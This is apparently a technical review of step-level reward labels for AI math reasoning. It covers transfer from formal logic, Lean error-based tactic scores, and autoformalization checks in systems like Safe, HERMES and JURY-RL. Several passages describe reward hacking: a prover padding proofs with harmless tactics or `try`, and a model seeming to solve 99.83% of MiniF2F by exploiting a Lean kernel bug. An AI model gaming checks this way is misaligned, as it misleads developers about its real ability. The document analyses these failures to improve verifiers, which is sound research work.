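On the unfamiliar tasks, FOVER's models did about as well as, and often better than, existing reward models trained on mathematics with human or rollout labels. On BBH, for example, the Qwen-based FOVER model scored 70.7%, compared with 67.1% for a model trained on PRM800K's human labels and 69.3% for one trained on labels from rollouts and a stronger model.

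The order reverses on mathematics. The first version reports average ProcessBench AUROCs of 87.6 for FOVER's Qwen model, 92.0 for the human labels and 95.3 for the combination of rollouts and a stronger model. Formal logic is not a substitute for good labels that a developer already has in the target domain.

Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of the labels. Kamoi and colleagues treat the two competing models as built on the same Qwen 2.5 7B, but *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) lists both as fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version specialised in mathematics. This difference could explain part of their lead in mathematics and part of their weakness elsewhere.

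The Llama models allow a fairer comparison, since FOVER and two rollout-trained models start from the same base. Their ProcessBench averages in the first version were close, at 75.9 for FOVER and 73.8 and 75.6 for the other two. The rollout-trained models, whose training data came from GSM8K and MATH, scored 8 to 11 points higher than FOVER on GSM8K, but FOVER scored 12 to 14 points higher on Omni-MATH.

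### Does the skill transfer, or only practice at the task?

The untrained baseline controls for the base model, the solutions and the prompt, but not for practice at giving one-word verdicts on steps. To score a whole solution in one pass, Kamoi and colleagues insert the word "correct" after every step as a dummy verdict. An untrained model therefore has a row of "correct" verdicts in its input before it produces its own, which probably makes it more likely to output "correct" again. In the paper's example outputs, its scores for five steps range from 0.94 to 1.00, including for a plainly wrong step. Fine-tuning on almost any balanced set of step labels might fix some of this.

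Several of the ablations fit that explanation. Training on 10,000 steps worked about as well as training on all 40,000, so the models pick up whatever they learn quickly. Qwen 3 4B, a newer and stronger model, improved by only 0.7 points on five best-of-7 benchmarks, compared with 5.5 for Llama. It may have needed less practice, though it also had less room to improve.

The kind of formal data also seems to matter less than one might expect. In the first version, training Llama on logic alone raised its ProcessBench average from 66.5 to 79.2, and training it on Isabelle proofs alone raised it to 83.5. Training it on both raised it to only 75.9. Logic formulas contain no arithmetic, so the gain from logic alone must come from a general checking skill or from practice at the task. The lower score from combining the two suggests that the results also vary considerably with the details of training.

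Other evidence points to real transfer. The rollout-trained Llama models also had extensive training in judging steps, yet did much worse than FOVER on Omni-MATH. FOVER's training also seems to have given the model some of the verifier's strictness. When a solution rounded 245/45 = 5.444… to 5.44, FOVER's Llama model scored the step 0.68, while the untrained model scored it 1.00. Practice with the format alone would not obviously lower a model's score for a rounded step.

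A cleaner control would train a model on the same steps with shuffled labels. Pisano and Navigli ran the next best control, using labels from a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Their problems are puzzles such as stacking blocks, written in a formal language that defines when each action is possible and what it changes. Software scores each action from 0 (impossible) to 1 (part of an optimal plan), and templates turn the actions into English. Pisano and Navigli trained reward models on existing labels, with and without an equal amount of planner data, so both models in each pair had practice at the task. MR-Ben, in the table below, is a benchmark of reasoning errors in mathematics, logic, medicine and the sciences.

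| Base model and existing labels | ProcessBench F1, without → with planner data | MR-Ben F1, without → with planner data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 30.9 → 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PRM800K | 46.9 → 49.3 | 28.1 → 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 → 44.0 | 8.2 → 22.5 |

The large gains in the last row come partly from correcting a bias towards accepting solutions. On Omni-MATH, the model trained only on Math-Shepherd labels accepted nearly everything, so it was right on 96.7% of sound solutions but only 4.0% of flawed ones. Adding planner data changed these figures to 79.7% and 13.6%, which raised F1 because F1 is low when either figure is low. With the better PRM800K labels, the gain in mathematics was about two points and came mainly from the easier problems, while F1 on Omni-MATH fell slightly for both models.

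The models trained with planner data also had twice as many training examples, so the planner's labels may not account for all of the gain. A model trained on planner data alone did worse on mathematics than models trained on either existing dataset.

These experiments make some transfer from formal steps to English likely, but it probably accounts for much less than the ten points by which FOVER beats an untrained model. The safest use of such labels is to supplement labels on ordinary solutions. Training on English sentences paired with Lean steps would depend less on transfer.

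### VeriBound's attempt at a guarantee

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain the transfer with a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of theorem that limits a trained model's error on new data. Without two extra terms that only loosen it, their main result is:

test error ≤ training error + Δ + D + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√m/δ)) / 2m]

Δ is the proportion of training steps that the verifier mislabels. D is the total variation distance between the distributions of training steps and test steps, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of steps. The last term shrinks as the number of training steps, m, grows. In that term, KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q, the distribution over possible models after training, is from P, the one chosen before seeing the data. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

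In this form, the inequality follows from standard results if the loss lies between 0 and 1, the training steps are drawn independently, and both domains use the same rule for what counts as correct. The rounding example casts doubt on the last condition, because a formal verifier rejects 245/45 = 5.44 and most human readers would accept it.

The larger difficulty is D. The set of all steps written in Isabelle or FLDx2 notation contains every training step and practically no step of an English solution, so D is about 1. The theorem then limits the error rate to roughly 100%, a limit that any model meets.

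The experiments in *VeriBound* don't fix this. Rahman and Alsharari tabulate values of D from 0.05 to 0.30 and report a bound of 0.252 for D = 0.30. Their own theorem makes this impossible, because the bound is a sum of non-negative terms that includes D, so it can't be less than D. They also list FOVER's best-of-5 accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, as 40.7%, whereas FOVER's first version reports 4.0% with Llama and 13.2% with Qwen.

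An empty bound isn't evidence against transfer either, since the true error may be far below it. A useful bound would have to measure distance by the features the reward model uses to judge a step. By that measure, a wrongly cited fact in FLDx2 and an unsupported claim in an English proof might be close together.

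## Labelling each tactic of a Lean proof

A model that learns from labels on Lean proofs in order to write Lean proofs doesn't need to transfer what it learns between formal and ordinary language. Kim and Yun label the tactics of such proofs during reinforcement learning. Lean checks every proof the model samples, and the labels enter the training objective directly, without a reward model.

### From an error log to a reward

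For each theorem, the model writes four complete proofs. Kim and Yun split each proof into tactics, ordered by where they start in the text, and run it through Lean. If Lean rejects the proof, they find the first tactic with an entry in the error log. Each tactic T in a proof Y then gets a score φ(Y, T):

- 1 if Lean accepts Y
- −0.05 if Lean rejects Y and T comes before the first error
- −0.1 if Lean rejects Y and T is the first tactic with an error or comes after it

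As in ordinary GRPO, all tokens of a proof share an advantage based on whether the proof succeeded. The first token of each tactic also gets φ − p, where p is the fraction of the four proofs that succeeded. Subtracting p makes the penalty for a failure larger on an easy theorem than on a hard one.

The proof below is a shorter version of the one showing that the sum of two even integers is even. Its third tactic refers to an assumption `hc` that doesn't exist (it should be `hb`). Suppose two of the four attempts succeed, so p = 0.5 and the outcome advantage of a failed proof is −1.

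| Tactic | Position | φ | φ − p | Total on first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rw [Even] at *` | before the error | −0.05 | −0.55 | −1.55 |
| `let ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha` | before the error | −0.05 | −0.55 | −1.55 |
| `let ⟨t, ht⟩ := hc` | first error | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| `use s + t` | after the error | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| `omega` | after the error | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.6 |

All other tokens in this proof get −1. In a successful attempt, first tokens get 1.5 and the others get 1.

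The location of the error makes little difference here, since −1.55 and −1.6 are almost the same. It matters more when all four attempts fail. All the rewards are then equal, so the outcome advantage is zero in practice, and p is zero too. The tactic scores are the only training signal left, and the penalty from the first error onward is twice the penalty before it.

These all-failed groups also show why an error-free tactic in a failed proof should score below zero. With a positive score, training would make such tactics more likely even though none of the attempts proved anything, and the model could collect reward by writing harmless tactics. STP-Lean, one of the models that Kim and Yun trained, already tended to write them. One of its failed proofs ends with a long string of `<;> assumption`, which tries to close any goals the previous tactic left. If there are none, it does nothing and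 can't fail.

Every penalty Kim and Yun tested was negative, but their theoretical appendix points towards positive scores. It models the value of a partial proof as the probability that all the remaining tactics will run without errors, which rises with each tactic that succeeds. This overstates what an error-free tactic achieves, because a proof can run without errors and still leave goals open.

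A proof that exceeds the 15-second limit counts as a failure, but its tactics score 0. Its first tokens therefore receive a slightly smaller penalty than those of a proof that fails quickly, which seems unintended.

### Results

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter models, STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on 10,000 samples from a set of 3.26 million machine-written proofs. They first fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on 500,000 proofs from the same set, because its own attempts were too poor to learn from. The models wrote only Lean, with no reasoning in English, and could use at most 1,024 tokens per proof. Training took less than a day on four graphics cards.

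They tested the models on two benchmarks. The MiniF2F test set has 244 problems, mainly from competitions, and the ProofNet test set has 186 problems from undergraduate textbooks. A problem counts as solved if Lean accepts at least one of 32 or 64 sampled proofs. The table gives the percentage solved, with standard deviations.

| Model and further training | MiniF2F, 32 samples | MiniF2F, 64 samples | ProofNet, 32 samples | ProofNet, 64 samples |
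|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, none | 55.9 ± 0.2 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 17.2 ± 0.0 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
| STP-Lean, outcome only | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| STP-Lean, outcome and tactics | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek, none | 54.9 ± 0.7 | 57.2 ± 0.2 | 16.8 ± 0.3 | 17.7 ± 0.0 |
| DeepSeek, outcome only | 55.3 ± 0.4 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.8 |
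| DeepSeek, outcome and tactics | 56.3 ± 0.6 | 57.8 ± 0.4 | 17.6 ± 0.8 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |

The largest gain is STP-Lean's rise from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, or about six more problems solved. Outcome rewards alone account for nearly half of that gain, so the tactic scores add about three problems. On ProofNet, STP-Lean gains two or three problems at 32 samples and none at 64.

Most of these differences are not much larger than the spread. The best evidence for the method is that adding tactic scores beat outcome-only training in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. However, the comparisons are not independent, because they come from only two pairs of trained models. The spread also probably understates the uncertainty. All the results come from final checkpoints, so the spread seems to measure variation between repeated samples from one trained model, not between training runs.

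When trained on tactic scores alone, STP-Lean reached 56.8% on MiniF2F and 17.9% on ProofNet at 64 samples, which is worse than with outcome rewards alone. The DeepSeek model reached 57.8% and 17.6%, about the same as with outcome rewards alone. Kim and Yun conclude that tactic scores give frequent feedback but lack an overall objective. That can't be the whole explanation, because φ is 1 for every tactic of a successful proof and so includes the outcome. Another possible reason is that the scores apply only to each tactic's first token, so the other tokens receive no reward signal.

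### Which parts of the method matter

Kim and Yun also trained STP-Lean with parts of the method changed:

| Variant | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| No first-error rule | 56.4 | 58.2 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| −0.1 for every tactic of a failed proof | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| −0.5 from the first error onward | 57.0 | 59.2 | 17.6 | 18.6 |
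| p not subtracted | 56.7 | 57.4 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| Score on every token of the tactic | 56.3 | 57.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Score on the last token | 56.7 | 57.5 | 17.2 | 17.7 |
| Score on the first token and some high-entropy tokens | 56.4 | 57.1 | 17.9 | 18.5 |
| Each tactic also credited with later scores | 55.3 | 57.5 | 18.1 | 18.6 |

In the third row, every tactic of a failed proof scores −0.1, so the scores don't show where the error is. They only repeat the outcome, with extra weight on the first token of each tactic. Yet this variant did slightly better than the full method on MiniF2F at 32 samples and only half a point worse at 64. Much of the gain on MiniF2F may therefore come from the extra weight on first tokens, which doesn't require step labels. The main evidence that locating the error helps comes from ProofNet, where the full method leads by about one point, or two problems.

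The score goes on the first token of each tactic, which fits this reading. That token is usually the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, so it largely determines what the model tries next. Moving the score to the last token, or spreading it over the whole tactic, lowered every result.

Removing the first-error rule also lowered all four results, by 0.7 to 1.2 points. The rule changes a tactic's score by only 0.05, and only for error-free tactics that come after the first error. The drop could be a real effect if it comes from theorems on which every attempt fails, but it could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

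The method in the last row assigns credit much as the step-reward version of GRPO from *DeepSeekMath* does. Kim and Yun found this way of assigning credit unstable, and they object that it can reward a bad tactic because of what follows it.

The method seems sensitive to such details. On MiniF2F at 64 samples, five of the eight variants did worse than outcome-only training, which reached 57.9%. These comparisons all use the same test problems as the main results, so if Kim and Yun chose their settings by these scores, the full method's lead partly results from that choice.

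Kim and Yun tried time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit was clearly the worst, and 15 seconds gave the best balance. Allowing 30 seconds did not help further and was sometimes worse than 10 or 15. Kim and Yun suggest that a tighter limit favours short, standard proofs, which generalise better.

### What an error-free tactic can hide

Lean's error log records whether a tactic ran, but a tactic can run without making progress towards a proof. If a proof goes wrong like the earlier `use s` proof and ends with an open goal but no failed tactic, every tactic scores −0.05, including the one that caused the proof to fail.

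Kim and Yun give an example of wasted steps from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. `omega` can't reason about an unknown function, so it failed and got −0.1. The nine substitutions were true but didn't advance the proof, and they got the milder score. The mistake was in the overall plan rather than in any single tactic.

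Some commands hide failure by design. According to Lean's reference manual, `try` runs another tactic and succeeds even if that tactic fails. A model could put `try` before any doubtful tactic to avoid an error. It would gain very little here, since these scores are negative anyway, but it could easily fool a labelling system that counted error-free tactics as correct.

Lean can also continue after an error. Lean's documentation describes a recovery setting that makes some tactics fill unsolved cases with `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. This makes later labels depend on how the author wrote the faulty step, as van Doorn (2024), in *have tactic error recovery*, showed with two versions of the same small proof. Both introduce a fact h with a faulty proof and then call `assumption`, which looks for a known fact that matches the goal:

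```
example : True := by
  have h : True :=
    False.elim          -- error
  assumption            -- second error: no goals

example : True := by
  have h : True := by
    exact False.elim    -- error
  assumption            -- no error
```

`assumption` fails with a confusing message in the first version but passes in the second, because Lean has added h to the known facts despite its faulty proof. Labelling each tactic separately would therefore give `assumption` different labels in the two versions, while the first-error rule marks it as incorrect in both. This consistency is a better argument for the rule than the small differences in test scores. The rule also covers tactics that Lean never reaches. A failure usually ends its block of tactics, and a tactic that doesn't run can't log an error.

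Even the division into tactics is not entirely clear. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) prints Lean's record for a proof with three tactics, `intro x`, `rw [h]` and `ring`, and the record has four entries because the `h` in `rw [h]` has its own entry.

Errors in the outcome label do the most damage, because every tactic in a proof labelled successful gets a score of 1. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion from September 2025, Andreas Gittis described a model that appeared to solve 99.83% of MiniF2F. All its proofs exploited the same bug. Lean's display showed no remaining goals, but the kernel rejected the proof, and the error message appeared on the theorem's name instead of on a tactic. A labeller that checked only the tactics and the remaining goals would have marked every step correct.

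Another risk is that a proof depends on a hidden `sorry` placeholder. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) listed the axioms behind every compiled proof from three provers, instead of only searching the text for `sorry`. It found no proofs that depended on `sorry` from two of the provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B. But *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, reports that such audits do find cases that compilation and a text search miss.

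### Other ways to learn from Lean's output

Using Lean's errors as step labels predates Kim and Yun. Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024) applied the first-error rule to Lean's compiler errors in *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4*. They used the labels to train a verifier that predicts whether a model's Lean output will compile. On three test sets, the verifier picked an output that compiles from several candidates 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 27% to 34% for a verifier trained only on whether the whole output compiled. The advantage of step labels was two to three points on each set, and it stayed at about two points after further training on better data.

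Lean's records contain more than errors, but *Leanabell-Prover-V2* found little use for the rest. Its baseline was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on success and failure alone, which solved 68.4% of MiniF2F with 32 samples. Each of three bonuses for successful proofs changed the result only slightly:

| Bonus | MiniF2F |
|---|---|
| None | 68.4% |
| Number of tactics | 69.2% |
| Use of powerful automatic tactics | 68.0% |
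| Reduction in the number of open goals | 67.2% |

The first bonus was supposed to encourage short proofs, but the formula as printed adds the number of tactics to the reward, which favours long ones. The third bonus gives no reward for splitting a theorem into two cases, which increases the number of open goals but may be exactly the right move.

The error log may be more useful as text for the model to read, because an error message can include details that a score of −0.1 leaves out, such as that a fact has the wrong type. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, the model receives Lean's error message and can then revise its proof. One revision raised the score of the same 7-billion-parameter model from 64.7% to 68.4%, and raised a stronger model's score from 75.4% to 76.6%.

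A learned reward model could in principle recognise the pointless tactics that Lean accepts. Ji and colleagues trained one, called Leibniz, which gives a proposed step separate scores from 1 to 5 for logic, fit with the current proof state, and clarity. To get finer scores than whole numbers, they average the five possible scores using the model's probabilities as weights, so 40% on 3 and 60% on 4 gives 3.6. The score for fit is meant to catch the pointless tactics that the error log misses, but it reintroduces the need for human labels. Experts scored all of the roughly 1,800 training examples, some of which contained deliberately planted errors. Kim and Yun did not compare their method with a learned reward model because they knew of no large set of step labels for Lean.

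### Stronger provers

The best systems passed the scores in these experiments long ago. According to Jiang and colleagues, Seed-Prover solved 243 of MiniF2F's 244 test problems in July 2025, and HILBERT reached 99.2% that September. These systems use far more computation per problem than 64 short attempts. HILBERT averaged more than 900 model calls on the problems it broke into parts. By contrast, *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents a small prover with fully open data and code that solves 50.8% with 16 attempts.

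MiniF2F is now of little use for measuring the strongest provers, though smaller ones still fail on some of its problems. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) compared four open models and found 22 problems (9.0%) that none of them solved. On altered versions of the problems, the share that none solved rose to 13.9%, so some of the success on the originals may depend on familiarity with them.

It is unclear whether tactic scores would help a stronger model. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, ordinary outcome-based reinforcement learning raised a weaker model from 63.1% to 65.5% but left DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B at 75.6%. The paper attributes this to training only on problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, since a strong model has few of these. Tactic scores could in theory extend training to problems the model never solves, because a failed proof still shows where the first error occurred.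 With Kim and Yun's scores, however, the model would learn from such problems only which tactics to avoid. Rewarding a good partial proof would require evidence that a tactic had brought the theorem closer to a proof, which Lean's error log doesn't provide.

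## Translating written solution steps into Lean

Most mathematical solutions are written in ordinary language, so a model must translate each step into a formal statement before Lean can check it. This translation, called autoformalization, can introduce errors.

### Safe's four states

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) checks written solutions in four stages. A language model splits the solution into steps. GPT-4o then writes a Lean theorem for each step, with the facts the step relies on as hypotheses and the step's result as the conclusion. Lean checks that the theorem is well formed, and a smaller model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, tries to prove it.

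Suppose a problem asks for the values of a and b that make a function defined in pieces continuous. One step, adapted from an example in Safe's prompt, argues that ax + 3 and x − 5 have to agree at x = 2, so 2a + 3 = 2 − 5 and a = −3. A good translation would be:

```
theorem test (a x : ℝ)
    (h₀ : a * x + 3 = x - 5)
    (h₁ : x = 2) :
    a = -3 := by sorry
```

GPT-4o gets up to three attempts to write a statement that Lean accepts with the placeholder `sorry` as its proof. The prover then gets up to 16 attempts to replace `sorry` with a real proof. Two tactics are enough here: `rw [h₁] at h₀` replaces x with 2, and `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, solves for a. Lean has checked only the algebra, because the statement includes as a hypothesis the claim that the two expressions must agree at x = 2.

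Every step ends in one of four states:

| State | Example |
|---|---|
| No check needed | "Let's find a first." |
| Not formalized | Lean rejects all three attempts at a statement |
| Proved | The step above |
| Not proved | The same step with the wrong result a = 3 |

Safe has no state for a refuted step, because it never tries to prove that a step is false.

Liu and colleagues ran the system on Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 MATH problems, which contained 43,652 steps. GPT-4o produced valid Lean for 30,809 of them, or 71% (the paper reports 72.2%), and these statements form a dataset called FormalStep. The prover proved 81.2% of the statements, which is 57% of all the steps. It proved 82.1% of the number theory statements and 72.3% of the geometry statements. The geometry figure probably overstates how well the method handles geometry. Only 873 of the statements are about geometry, which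 is hard to express in Lean, so many of the harder geometry steps may never have reached the prover.

### What a failed proof shows

A proof attempt can fail because the step is wrong, the translation is wrong, or the prover is too weak. In Safe, GPT-4o-mini compared the FormalStep statements with the original steps and rated 5,733 translations as poor. The prover failed on 5,792 statements. Poor translations could therefore account for almost all the failures, although some poor translations are probably provable.

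Suppose 50 of every 1,000 formalized steps are wrong and the prover proves none of these. At Safe's overall rate, the prover would fail on 188 steps, 138 of them correct, so only 27% of failures would indicate a real error. With 100 wrong steps, the figure would be 53%. Using these failures as "incorrect" labels would penalize a model for many correct steps.

The states carry some information. Among proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps the prover failed to prove. This comparison can't give an error rate for the states, because a solution with a wrong answer usually contains many correct steps.

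Liu and colleagues score whole solutions because they judge translation and proving too noisy to give exact rewards for single steps. They use an LSTM, a small, older type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Its only input is the sequence of states, such as "proved, proved, not proved, no check needed", and it is trained on about 2,000 solutions to predict whether the final answer is right. Safe then weights this score and multiplies it by the score from an ordinary process reward model.

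The table shows best-of-5 accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, with solutions by Llama 3.1:

| Way of choosing among five solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5% |
| Formal states alone | 55.1% |
| Best single reward model (Math-Shepherd) | 58.1% |
| Best pair of ordinary reward models | 59.6% |
| Safe (formal states and a process reward model) | 60.0% |

Most of Safe's advantage over Math-Shepherd could come from combining two different scores, since combining two ordinary reward models works almost as well. On solutions from three other models, Safe beat the best such pair by 0.6 to 2.3 points.

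Safe also requires many model queries. On average, each step took 1.02 translation attempts and 6.97 proof attempts. With a limit of eight attempts, the prover averaged 2.67 and still proved over 80% of the statements. Liu and colleagues estimate that checking a step takes four to eight times as many model queries as scoring it with a process reward model.

Stronger models leave less room for improvement. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reran Safe with a newer translator and prover. On MATH-500, Safe reached 96.4% with solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with 96.5% for a majority vote. With solutions by DeepSeek-V3.2, it reached 97.3%, compared with 97.2%.

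### Translations that change the meaning

A bad translation can make a true step false or a false step provable. Lean treats a bare 7 as a natural number unless the context says otherwise, and its division of natural numbers rounds down. Forgetting this can cause either error:

| Written step | Lean statement | Result in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Half of 7, doubled, is 7 (true) | `7 / 2 * 2 = 7` | False, because 7 / 2 is 3 |
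| 7 divided by 2 is 3 (false) | `7 / 2 = 3` | Provable |

A false step can also become provable when its mistake ends up among the hypotheses. In one of Safe's examples, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and a solution concludes that the original price was $36. The theorem assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price. If a solution wrongly used 0.6, a translator that followed it would too, and Lean would accept a proof that the original price was $24. The translator has to take such facts from the problem, not from the step it is translating.

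Some translations are provable because they claim less than the step does. Suppose a step claims that a function is smallest at x = 5, and the Lean statement says only that the function has a smallest value. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Verification*, a benchmark for applied mathematics, found that models often use this loophole and prove that a solution exists without finding it. Their remedy is to make the model write its answer as a definition first, and then prove that this particular answer has the required property. (Program specifications can be too weak in the same way.)

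Finally, a translation can add an impossible hypothesis, from which any conclusion follows. One of the examples in *HERMES* concerns the last digit of a huge power of 24. The written step says that 24ⁿ ends in 6 when n is even, and the Lean version assumes this for every even natural number n. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, which is even, and 24⁰ is 1. The hypothesis is therefore false, and it would prove this false statement just as well:

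```
theorem test
    (h : ∀ n : ℕ, Even n → 24 ^ n ≡ 6 [MOD 10]) :
    24 ^ 2 ≡ 7 [MOD 10]
```

A proof that depends on impossible hypotheses is called vacuous. The conclusion in the published example is true, so the mistake does no harm there, but a label based on a vacuous proof is no evidence of whether the step is correct. An earlier error in the solution can also make later proofs vacuous if the translator includes the incorrect claim as a hypothesis.

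Even a careful translator may have to choose between conventions, and the definition used in the Lean statement can change a step's label. Ospanov and colleagues give arctan x = arccot(1/x) for negative x as an example of a mistaken claim. It is false if arccot takes values between 0 and π, but true under another common convention, where they lie between −π/2 and π/2.

### How well the remedies work

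When Lean rejects a malformed statement, the translator can try again. In *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), half of the translations needed more than one attempt before Lean could evaluate them. Most of these succeeded by the third attempt, and a few needed five. Retrying doesn't correct errors in meaning, because all the bad translations above are well-formed Lean and so aren't rejected.

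The most common remedy is to ask a language model whether the Lean statement matches the original. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, tested this on 800 problems, each with a correct translation and several wrong ones that differed from it by only a few characters.

| Checker | Wrong translations accepted | Correct translations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 8.3% | 32.4% |
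| Qwen3-32B | 9.5% | 26.3% |
| Both must accept | 5.8% | 40.3% |

If 200 of every 1,000 translations were wrong, QwQ-32B alone would accept 541 correct translations and 17 wrong ones, so about 3.0% of the accepted translations would be wrong. Requiring both models to agree would reduce this to 2.4% but discard another 63 correct translations. At these rates, checking with QwQ-32B is well worth doing, but adding the second model helps little.

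These rates don't carry over from one system to another. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also uses QwQ-32B, but with a different prompt. On translations of MATH-500 problems, its checker has an accuracy of 85.3% and accepts 94.9% of the correct translations, and 87.7% of the translations it accepts are correct. These figures imply that it accepts about 53% of the wrong translations. The implied rates on two other benchmarks are 48% and 19%. Anyone who uses such a check for step labels should therefore measure both kinds of error on their own steps, since accuracy alone doesn't show how many wrong translations the checker accepts.

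Back-translation is another way to check that a Lean statement matches the original step. In HERMES, a model translates the Lean statement back into English without relying on the original wording, and a model then compares the two English versions. This can expose a missing condition or a changed number, but it can miss a difference that English doesn't show. For example, `7 / 2 = 3` is true in Lean for natural numbers because division rounds down, but the obvious back-translation is "7 divided by 2 is 3", which matches the false step.

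Ospanov and colleagues had people audit statements that had passed the back-translation check. The auditors judged 86% of the translations faithful on MATH and 80% on AIME. Half of the audited steps were ones the prover had failed to prove, a much larger share than in normal use. If bad translations are harder to prove, the error rate in normal use would be lower. The audit doesn't show how many bad translations back-translation had already removed.

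HERMES also tries to prove the negation of each step, which allows three verdicts: proved, refuted and undecided. A refutation is much better evidence of error than a failed proof, because it rules out a weak prover as the cause, but a bad translation can still produce one. If the translator had written x = 3 instead of x = 2 in the continuity example, the hypotheses would give a = −5/3, and Lean could correctly refute a = −3 even though the written step is right.

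Contradictory hypotheses prove both a conclusion and its negation, so trying to prove both could in principle expose them. However, the published HERMES algorithm tries the original statement first and marks the step as correct if the proof succeeds. A more direct test would be to have the prover try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone, before trying to prove the conclusion. If it found one, the translation would be useless. Failing to find one would not show that the hypotheses are consistent, but the test would catch simple cases such as n = 0 above.

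### Lean's verdict as a training reward

JURY-RL trains models on problems without known answers by translating only the final answer into Lean, which is easier than translating every step. For each problem, the model writes eight solutions, and Lean checks only the most common answer. If that answer passes, every solution that reached it gets a reward, regardless of its steps. These are outcome labels, but the experiment also measures how often a Lean-based pipeline is wrong.

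Of the answers the pipeline accepted, 84.5% were correct, and it accepted 88.0% of the correct answers. A language model acting as judge accepted 96.1% of the correct answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct. Chen and colleagues put the false-positive rate of the Lean prover itself at zero and attribute the pipeline's errors to the stages before it. So even with a consistency check, the pipeline accepted some wrong answers, mostly because Lean had proved a different statement from the intended one.

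Coverage depends on the subject matter. The translator produced valid Lean for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems. Checking a batch of 128 new problems added about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 100, while the judge added 80. Stored results reduce the added time later in training.

When Lean finds no proof, JURY-RL treats the result as inconclusive. It gives the most common answer a slight penalty and distributes small rewards and penalties among the other answers. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 43.9% over nine benchmarks, the same as when it was trained on the known answers. It averaged 43.2% when it was given no reward after a failed proof.

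A third variant rewarded the most common answer even when the proof failed, and averaged 34.2%. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that rewarding unverified answers is dangerous, but by the paper's formulas plain majority voting uses the same reward, and it averaged 41.4%. Unless the implementations differ in some other way, training varies enough between runs to produce this seven-point gap, so the 0.7-point gain over giving no reward means very little.

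*FANS* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2025), an earlier system that uses Lean to choose between answers, treats successful proofs more cautiously. If too few solutions support the answer Lean verified, FANS discards the proof and falls back on a majority vote, in case the translation was wrong. Adding FANS to a reward model raised accuracy on MATH-500 by about one point.

### Verdicts while the model reasons

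HERMES comes closer to labelling steps. A model solving a problem can send a step to Lean and get the result before continuing. The model chooses which steps to check, and DeepSeek-V3.2 checked an average of 5.5 steps per problem on MATH and 10.4 on AIME. The system stores the proved steps and adds the most relevant ones to later statements as hypotheses. This lets later checks build on earlier steps, but a step proved by mistake can then affect later results.

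Over five runs, HERMES raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average accuracy on AIME 2025 from 49.3% to 74.7%, while a majority vote over five ordinary solutions reached 58.7%. An experiment with the older DeepSeek-V3.1 suggests that the gain comes from the prover's better verdicts rather than from making the model stop and reconsider. When Ospanov and colleagues replaced the prover with Lean's built-in solvers, the model could still pause to have steps checked, but its accuracy on AIME dropped from 66.7% to 50.0%, close to the 48.0% it averaged without HERMES. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, however, so the drop amounts to five problems.

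This is indirect evidence that the verdicts are often right. Ospanov and colleagues don't report how often a "correct" or "incorrect" verdict agrees with a human judgement of the written step, which somebody would need to know before training on the verdicts. They found that with a single translation attempt per step, bad translations caused more than 60% of the undecided checks. With more attempts, this share fell to 10% or less, and the prover became the main obstacle. Geometry and trigonometry made up about 40% of the undecided steps they examined. Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, has roughly 5,800 declarations in geometry, compared with over 56,000 in algebra.

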